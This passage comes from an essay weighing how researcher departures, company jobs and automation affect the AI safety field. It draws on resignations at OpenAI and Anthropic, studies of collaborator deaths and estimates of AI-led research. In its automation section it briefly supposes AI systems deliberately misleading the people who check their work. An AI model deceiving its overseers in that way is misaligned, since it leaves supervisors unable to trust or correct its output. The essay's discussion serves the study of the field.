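| Lilian Weng, OpenAI | November 2024 | Thinking Machines | Unclear |
| Three Epoch AI researchers | 2025 | Founded Mechanize | Founding an AI company |
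| Joe Carlsmith, Open Philanthropy | October 2025 | Anthropic | Nonprofit to company |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | August 2026 | METR | Company to outside safety work |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Left the AI industry | Out of capabilities work |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | By October 2026 | Not known | Unknown |

The founding of Anthropic shows how one founder's move can matter more than everyone else's. 80,000 Hours links the departures from OpenAI to differing views on safety. By 2025 McAleese credited Anthropic with 40 full-time safety researchers, nearly six for each of the seven people who left. Some of those 40, like Leike, would have been doing safety research anyway. Anthropic also trains frontier models, so its founders added a competitor to the race that many of them had worried about. People who think OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have moved just as fast without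 Anthropic will count its founding as a large gain, while those who think competition between the companies is the main danger may count it as the field's most harmful departure.

Two years after Anthropic's founding, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, the team received about 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it that month. Fortune described Leike's new position at Anthropic as basically the same job, so the field lost almost nothing when he left OpenAI, though OpenAI lost him.

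Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated to Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, taking the number from about 30 people to about 16. Both figures are his recollection, and they depend on who counts as working on AGI safety.

Three of the six people in the table who left OpenAI in 2024, Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage, clearly continued in safety work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Schulman, who had led alignment work, and Weng, who had led safety, ended up at Thinking Machines, an AI start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Their work there may or may not involve safety research. If half of the 14 or so people in Kokotajlo's estimate also stayed in the field, the field lost about seven researchers. This is a rough guide, because well-known people can raise money for their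 own projects more easily than junior colleagues.

OpenAI's safety leadership has kept changing since then. According to Gizmodo, the company disbanded a second team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Its former leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July. A few days later, another safety leader, Heidecke, was leaving too. Closing a team doesn't remove its members from the field, but each change of leadership can interrupt projects and leave junior staff without the person who was training them, which retention figures don't measure.

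Mechanize is harder to classify. Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil founded it in 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and had received money from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI models, and its stated aim is to automate all work. This is capabilities work by most definitions. Whether the founders left AI safety depends on whether measuring AI progress belongs to the field. Many people in AI safety rely on Epoch's data, but the data are also useful to investors and AI companies, and people can collect them without being worried about catastrophe.

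Jacob Coxon, whose resignation was one of the two most prominent of 2026, left capabilities work, so the departure is not attrition from AI safety. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the resignation post, in which Coxon said he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On the earlier scale, leaving that work is a move from −0.5 to 0, a gain of half a researcher-year annually. This doesn't count any effect on public opinion from the post, which Axios reported had over 115 million views.

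Coxon decided to leave the industry after only four months at Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Coxon told Axios that staff had to stay for six months before their shares vested, so leaving meant giving up all the Anthropic equity but keeping shares in OpenAI. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected pressure to race to eventually force it to cut corners.

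Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger was speaking as an individual, and he stayed at the company.

Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that the resulting failures were growing with the power of its systems, but also described former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Robinson does not appear to have announced a new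 job. If the next one is at a policy institute, the field will have lost almost nothing, and a retention study that counted Robinson as having left the field in October would be wrong.

### Influence and access

The main argument for joining a company is that much of the important work happens there. 80,000 Hours points out that a safety researcher inside a frontier company may have stronger models, more computing power, better information and better collaborators than one outside. People who write a company's safety procedures can also talk to the staff who must follow them. On this view, someone who moves from a nonprofit to a company safety team becomes more productive, which is what the supporter assumes in assigning +1.5.

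Carlsmith moved to Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the new job as helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Only someone at Anthropic can do that job. Carlsmith thought it might be the best available way to reduce AI risk, but was openly uncertain about this and supported restraint in building more powerful AI.

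Influence can also spread between companies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying stronger safeguards to more capable models probably led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But it advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture, and regards any such effect as a bonus.

The Superalignment team is the best evidence against relying on access to a company's resources. If it received 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, it got between a twentieth and a tenth of what the company had promised. A company can withdraw resources whenever its commercial needs change, and a researcher who gave up an independent post to get them can do little except resign. Someone considering such a job would do well to ask what resources the team has received in the past year.

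Company jobs also teach skills that people can take elsewhere. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Leung and Kokotajlo as former staff who put their experience to use. But the value of those skills depends on people leaving the company and staying in safety work.

Suppose a year of company work is worth half as much as a year at a nonprofit, and a researcher spends three years at a company before returning to a nonprofit for the remaining seven years of a ten-year horizon. The loss over those three years is equivalent to 1.5 nonprofit years. If the experience makes the researcher 30% more productive, the expected gain after returning is 1.8 years at 5% annual attrition, which exceeds the loss, but only 1.3 at 15%, which doesn't. If a quarter of the people who plan to return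 never do, the gain at 5% attrition also falls to 1.3. Justifying a company job by the work that will follow it therefore requires predicting whether the researcher will return and how long they will stay.

### Speeding up AI

Most jobs at a frontier AI company help it build powerful AI sooner, either directly through research or indirectly through sales, fundraising and operations. 80,000 Hours considers this a strong argument against working there, and recommends avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. It makes exceptions for roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, and thinks some people will do the most good in them.

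Safety research can also speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This technique made models easier to control, and arguably also more useful and profitable. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does.

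80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the common defence of capabilities jobs that someone else would take them anyway. It argues that the person who gets an offer is probably better than the next candidate, and that fast hiring at high salaries suggests the companies are short of talent.

An anonymous adviser quoted in the same article supports this point with numbers. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities adds only a six-thousandth to the total. One more safety researcher in a field of 1,100 adds a share more than five times as large. A capabilities job could therefore be worthwhile if the person learns enough there to become a much better safety researcher later.

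The weakness of this calculation is that a typical conference author has little effect on frontier models. One more person makes a 50-person team that trains a company's largest model 2% larger. The people AI companies most want to hire are also the most likely to end up on such a team.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether a cautious company should take part in the race. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that many of its competitors don't want to slow down and would be pleased if it dropped out, because they would be more likely to win and could hire its staff. He adds that, while it competes, Anthropic can develop cheap safety measures that others might copy.

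Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, disagrees. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026), he rejects the claim that each company has to reach self-improving AI before its rivals or China do. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he doesn't condemn those who stay. But he argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release.

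That claim is about the total effect of company safety teams, and it can be true even if individual members do a lot of good. If a team's work made each new model 10% less dangerous but led the company to release models 20% more often, the yearly risk would rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If releases became only 5% more frequent, the risk would fall by 5.5%. Nobody has good estimates of either number, which is why experienced people can reach opposite conclusions about the same teams.

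Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that needs staff and is trying to build AI that is safe by design. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and LawZero gives people who leave somewhere to go. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. If half of that went on staff at $200,000 each a year, it would pay for 500 person-years.

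### Loyalty and freedom to speak

People who join an AI company to make it safer may come to see the risks as their colleagues do. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against company jobs for this reason. Employees are unlikely to change their minds completely at companies that take the risks somewhat seriously, but they mostly hear from people the company selected for believing in its decisions. Attrition rates wouldn't count those whose views changed, since they would still have "safety" in their job titles.

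Pay can also keep people at AI companies, because pay packages often reward staying, at least for the first few years. Some employees stay longer than they think they should. 80,000 Hours advises staff to keep savings and friends outside the company and to be ready to quit.

Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an atmosphere close to resignation at Anthropic, where people had accepted that the race would happen and tried to do their own part safely. Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) gives a more sympathetic account. It describes safety researchers as feeling trapped, because less conscientious people will take over if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton also mentions that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. Financial incentives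 are therefore a poor explanation for why at least some senior people stay.

Employees may also lose some freedom to criticise. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity unless they signed agreements that barred them from disparaging the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Carlsmith showed the post about joining Anthropic to the communications staff of both employers before publishing it, while stressing that the views were personal. But Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives. Such a warning may carry more weight from someone whose shares would lose value if the public took it seriously.

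Benton left because outsiders can't see what happens at the frontier, and now works for METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems independently of the companies. Benton thinks governments won't restrain AI development as long as a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Inside experience may be especially useful in a job like Benton's, which is a reason for some people to work at a company for a while and then leave. If every safety researcher followed Bengio's advice at once, METR would have nobody who shared its concerns to talk to inside the companies.

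80,000 Hours summarises its recommendation on working at AI companies as "it's complicated". It tells readers to judge the particular role and company, and to leave if they conclude that the work is harmful. In newer, more urgent guidance, it tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It cites OpenAI employees who obtained clarifications and commitments from the company after raising concerns about its political activities. This case is evidence that staff can sometimes change a company's conduct from inside, although 80,000 Hours doesn't say how much difference the commitments made.

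80,000 Hours discloses ties between the advisers and the companies. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded. He is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues more broadly that effective altruism as a whole is too entangled with the companies to oppose them, and too willing to let AI inherit the future.

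### What share sales could change

Anthropic's IPO may soon weaken employees' financial reasons to stay. Once they can sell most of their shares in spring 2027, some will have enough money never to work again. If a fifth of the company's safety staff left then, the loss would equal about four and a half years of ordinary attrition at 5% a year. A study of retention at Anthropic that ended in 2026 would miss those departures.

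The effect on the field would depend on what they did next. Over the next ten years, a researcher with a 5% chance of leaving each year will work 7.9 years on average. If that researcher instead retires and gives $5 million to AI safety, the gift pays for 25 person-years at $200,000 each, so the field may gain more than it loses even if the new people are only half as productive. This comparison is fair only if the researcher had to retire to make the gift. If they would have given the same amount while continuing to work, the field loses an expected 7.9 years of work when they retire.

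Former employees may also start new safety organisations, as Kokotajlo did after leaving OpenAI. These would add fewer people to the field than they employ. If a founder hires ten researchers and eight come from other safety groups, the field initially grows by two. The eight vacancies help the many fellowship graduates looking for permanent posts, provided the groups that lost staff still have the money and are willing to hire newcomers. Other employees could use their wealth to found AI companies, which by the critic's values would cancel out several new safety organisations.

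Selling all their shares could make it easier for people to move from AI companies to governments or independent evaluators, which 80,000 Hours warns may be wary of hiring anyone with a financial stake in an AI company. Donated shares could create a conflict of interest for nonprofits. An organisation that plans its budget around Anthropic stock benefits when the price rises, but its job may be to recommend that Anthropic delay a model.

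## What is lost when a researcher leaves and what remains

When a researcher leaves AI safety, the field loses their future work but keeps their papers, the colleagues they trained and any organisation they founded that can run without them. The real loss can be much smaller than the one whole person counted in an attrition rate, or several times larger if the person was a mentor.

### What leaves and what stays

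| Part of the contribution | After the person leaves | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Future research | Stops | Filling the post |
| Unwritten judgement, such as which methods failed and why | Mostly goes with them | Good records and a handover |
| Working relationships | End, unless colleagues move together | Keeping teams intact |
| Mentoring | Stops | Other mentors with time to spare |
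| Papers, data and software | Stay, but go out of date | Maintenance |
| Trained colleagues | Stay, and leave at their own rate | Better retention |
| Organisations | Stay, if someone else can run them | A successor |

Suppose someone does five years of research and then leaves, with ten years to go before the horizon. At 15% annual attrition, they would have worked another 5.2 years on average, and the field loses that work. It keeps the five years of finished research. If they also trained two people who would not otherwise have joined, those two can be expected to work 10.4 more years between them. Counting this recruit as a failure would therefore leave out about 15 researcher-years.

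The same mistake exaggerates depreciation in a model that, like Cook and Corlouer's, combines people and knowledge in a single stock. If half the stock is people, who leave at 15% a year, and half is knowledge, which decays at 3% a year, the stock loses 9% in a year, not 15%.

Mentors are the main exception. Suppose a mentor with ten years left does research and also trains one newcomer a year, training takes a year, and everyone leaves at 15% a year. The mentor can expect to do 5.2 years of research, and the newcomers another 15 between them. If no other mentor has time for those newcomers, the field loses about 20 researcher-years when the mentor leaves, nearly four times the mentor's own work. If three quarters of the newcomers find another mentor, the field loses about nine.

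### When a collaborator dies

A researcher's effect on colleagues when they leave is hard to measure, because researchers often leave when a project is going badly and their colleagues' output might have fallen anyway. Economists avoid this problem by studying deaths, which are rarely related to how well a collaboration was going.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They compared 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. After a death, the coauthors' yearly output fell by 8.2%, or by 5.3% excluding papers written with the scientist who died. Both figures weight each paper by how often its journal is cited. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, perhaps because existing grants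 and ideas lasted that long, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering.

The eminent scientists had 47 coauthors each on average, so a 5.3% fall in the coauthors' output equals the whole output of about 2.5 coauthors. The eminent scientists had published about 1.6 times as many papers as their coauthors, so this indirect loss is roughly 1.5 times the output of the scientist who died. The calculation is rough, and it counts some papers more than once if several coauthors would have written them together.

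The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or contacts. They did no worse than the others if their collaborator had close ties to the main US funder of medical research or worked at the same institution. But those who worked on the topics most similar to their collaborator's had a larger decline. It was 12.2% according to the paper's text, although the coefficients in its table imply about 17%, compared with 6.5% for everyone else.

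Former trainees of the scientists who died lost no more than other coauthors, which suggests that the benefits of training last after the mentor dies. However, the study excluded trainees less than five years past their final degree and covered only people who had gone on to faculty jobs, so it can't show what happens to a student who loses a supervisor halfway through a project, which is the more worrying case for AI safety.

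Most researchers are not eminent, and *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) provides better evidence about ordinary ones. It uses US tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and compares their 14,150 surviving co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar people who were still alive. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%.

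An inventor who died had about three co-inventors on average, so the total loss after eight years was about 45% of one co-inventor's output. The loss was concentrated among people who had worked closely with the inventor, and did not spread through the rest of the firm. Most of it was inventions that the survivor would have made with the person who died. Jaravel and colleagues also found that partnerships become more valuable over time, which is better explained by people learning to work together than by some pairs being a good match from the start. Someone who loses a collaborator of six years therefore can't replace them just by finding someone with the same skills.

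This kind of loss is partly avoidable. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But past collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. When an AI safety organisation closes, funders could offer a grant to a whole team instead of asking each member to apply separately. GovAI's founding team moved together when it left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

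### Newcomers after a leading scientist dies

A field can recover from a scientist's death even if the scientist's collaborators do not. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 small subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been working before they died with about 31,000 similar subfields. After the deaths, papers by the scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%.

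Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the fall in their output reduced the total by about 2%, while the rise among non-collaborators added nearly 8%. Overall output rose by about 5%, which is not clearly distinguishable from no change. Within five years, the extra papers by non-collaborators fully made up for the collaborators' decline. These totals exclude the dead scientists' own papers, so non-collaborators may not have made up for those.

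The new authors came mainly from other fields. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were more likely than usual to become highly cited. The 2019 study found little sign that eminent scientists had used their control of funding or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. After the death, though, fewer newcomers arrived if the scientist's collaborators were a tight-knit group or had influence over funding and publication.

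The coauthors' losses were lasting, but adding them up overstates the damage to the field because other people took up some of the work.

### How far these results apply to AI safety

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results on the American life sciences to fields with a different structure. The American life sciences have more than 200,000 medical school faculty and many small, fairly independent subfields. AI safety has between 1,100 and a few thousand people, and a topic within it may have only ten. If one of them leaves, there may be nobody in a related area to take over.

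Two other differences point to larger losses in AI safety. The 2008 study found that younger coauthors lost the most, with no clear effect on people more than 25 years past their final degree, and few AI safety researchers have nearly that much experience. Recovery also takes time, and five years is a short period in the history of biology but half of a ten-year horizon. AI safety could therefore suffer most of the harm from losing a leading researcher and see little of the benefit from newcomers.

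Unlike researchers who die, people who leave AI safety can hand over their projects, answer questions and sometimes return. Someone who joins an AI company may have to stop discussing certain work, but even then the break is less complete than a death. Newcomers could also come from machine learning, a much larger neighboring field. It is uncertain whether they would come within a year or two, because the biologists who moved between subfields mostly kept their jobs and funding, while someone who moves into AI safety may have to find both.

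The indirect loss is therefore probably smaller than the loss of a typical researcher's own future work, but it could be larger for the few people who supervise many others or supply the ideas for a whole topic. A single attrition rate hides this difference. A field that lost 5% of its staff could be worse off than one that lost 10%, depending on who left.

### Turnover that helps

Some departures leave the field better off. If funding fixes the number of posts, a person badly suited to research holds a place someone else could fill. Suppose a replacement needs a year of training and then produces one unit of output a year, and each person has a 15% chance of leaving each year. Over five years, replacing the original researcher raises output if they were producing less than about 0.74 units a year. If training takes two years, the threshold falls to about 0.51. Counting the mentor's time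 would lower both thresholds.

This benefit depends on the right people leaving. Short trial contracts sort people better than a funding crisis, which may drive out the most productive researchers first.

New people can also question assumptions that established researchers have stopped noticing. The 2019 study is the best evidence for this, since the newcomers' papers were unusually influential and used different sources. AI safety may be especially prone to leaving assumptions unquestioned, because a few funders and senior researchers heavily influence which ideas get money. But the study doesn't imply that leading researchers should leave. The newcomers had mostly held back because they didn't want to compete with a famous person, and a funder could encourage newcomers by setting aside grants for people who disagree with the prevailing approach.

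Former researchers can also be useful elsewhere. A civil servant who once tested AI models for dangerous behaviour may know which questions to ask a company, and an engineer with the same background may notice a risk that colleagues miss. If such a person spends a tenth of their time on these problems and is as productive in that time as before, they still contribute 0.1 researcher-years a year, although a retention study would count them as having left. There appears to be no good estimate of how often former researchers contribute in this way. Their contributions probably offset a small part of the loss from most departures and a large part from a few.

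### Skills going out of date

Someone can stay in AI safety for ten years and still lose much of what they learned at the start. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly the skills required in each occupation changed. They describe the value of experience as a race between learning on the job and old skills becoming obsolete. American graduates in computer science, engineering and business started with an earnings advantage that shrank rapidly, and they tended to move into slower-changing occupations as they gained experience.

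AI safety has already been through changes of this kind. In the late 2010s, many researchers studied small agents that learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds, for example to find ways to stop them from causing damage their instructions hadn't mentioned. The leading systems are now built around language models, and much of that work no longer applies directly. People who had worked out how image-recognition networks detect curves or dogs' heads also had to develop new techniques for language models.

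Other methods remained useful after the change. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and companies later used the same basic approach to train chatbots. Detailed knowledge of one type of model seems to become outdated quickly, while skill in designing experiments and spotting misleading results seems to last much longer. A training programme that expects its graduates to work for a decade should therefore spend more time on those skills.

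A yearly loss of relevance has the same effect as extra attrition, as does a discount rate. If a researcher's skills lose 10% of their value each year and the researcher learns nothing new, the expected work over ten years at 5% yearly attrition falls from 7.9 effective years to 5.2. Spending a tenth of working time on staying up to date would leave 7.1, if that were enough to prevent the decline. Time spent learning is therefore worthwhile, but people on four-month contracts may find it hard to set aside.

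Losing experienced people also does less harm if their skills are outdated, because recent recruits have learned the newer methods. *Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024), a study of inventors, suggests that younger inventors' more recent skills may be better suited to current technology. It measures how recent an inventor's knowledge is by the age of the work their patents cite. Applying the same measure to AI safety papers could show whether long-serving researchers keep up with new methods.

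### Automation of research

Skills also lose value when AI systems can do the work themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

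Claude did this work under human supervision, so 26% is not the share of staff that Anthropic could do without. The estimate also covers AI development in general, and safety research could be easier to automate if it mostly consists of running tests, or harder if progress depends on choosing the right question.

An outside assessment by the evaluator METR also found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check how METR weighed that evidence.

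Automation could make early recruitment less valuable by shortening the time in which a trained person matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. If the trend continued from there, AI could complete tasks of about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work, by the end of a two-year training period begun then. Much of what the person had trained to do might no longer need a person.

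But automation could make experienced people more valuable. If AI does 26% of the work and people do the rest, each year of human labour supports about 1.35 years of research. If AI does 90%, each year of labour supports ten. Losing an experienced supervisor would then remove ten years' worth of research each year, unless someone else could take over. The loss would matter even more if the AI systems might make subtle mistakes or deliberately mislead the people checking their work, because a newcomer is less likely to notice.

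The table compares the two possibilities over ten years, assuming that there is no training time and that the value of an hour of human work changes at a steady rate. It gives expected work in years at today's value.

| Value of an hour of human work | 5% attrition | 15% attrition | Work lost at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% a year | 3.7 years | 2.8 years | 25% |
| Stays the same | 7.9 years | 5.2 years | 34% |
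| Rises by 20% a year | 23.2 years | 13.0 years | 44% |

If human work is losing value, the field gains less from recruiting early and loses less when people leave. Keeping experienced people matters much more if human work is gaining value, because their most productive years are still to come. Both could happen in the same field, since automation could reduce the value of people who run routine experiments while raising the value of those who decide which experiments to run.

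How long that second group keeps its advantage depends on how quickly AI acquires good research judgement. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at a difficult point in a project. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. However, BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that the test used sessions in which the researcher then took a wrong turn. The results therefore don't show that Claude's judgement was usually better than a researcher's.

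Anthropic also cautioned at the time that Claude had not yet shown the taste to pick the most important problems. The other measures have risen so quickly that it would be risky to plan a ten-year career on the assumption that Claude will still lack that taste.

Automation also affects how researchers gain experience. Many learn by running experiments, fixing code and checking other people's results, and AI is taking over these tasks first. If organisations stop hiring juniors because AI is cheaper, they will have fewer people to promote when their senior researchers leave. A field that expects to need human supervisors in eight years may therefore have to pay juniors to do some work that AI could already do.
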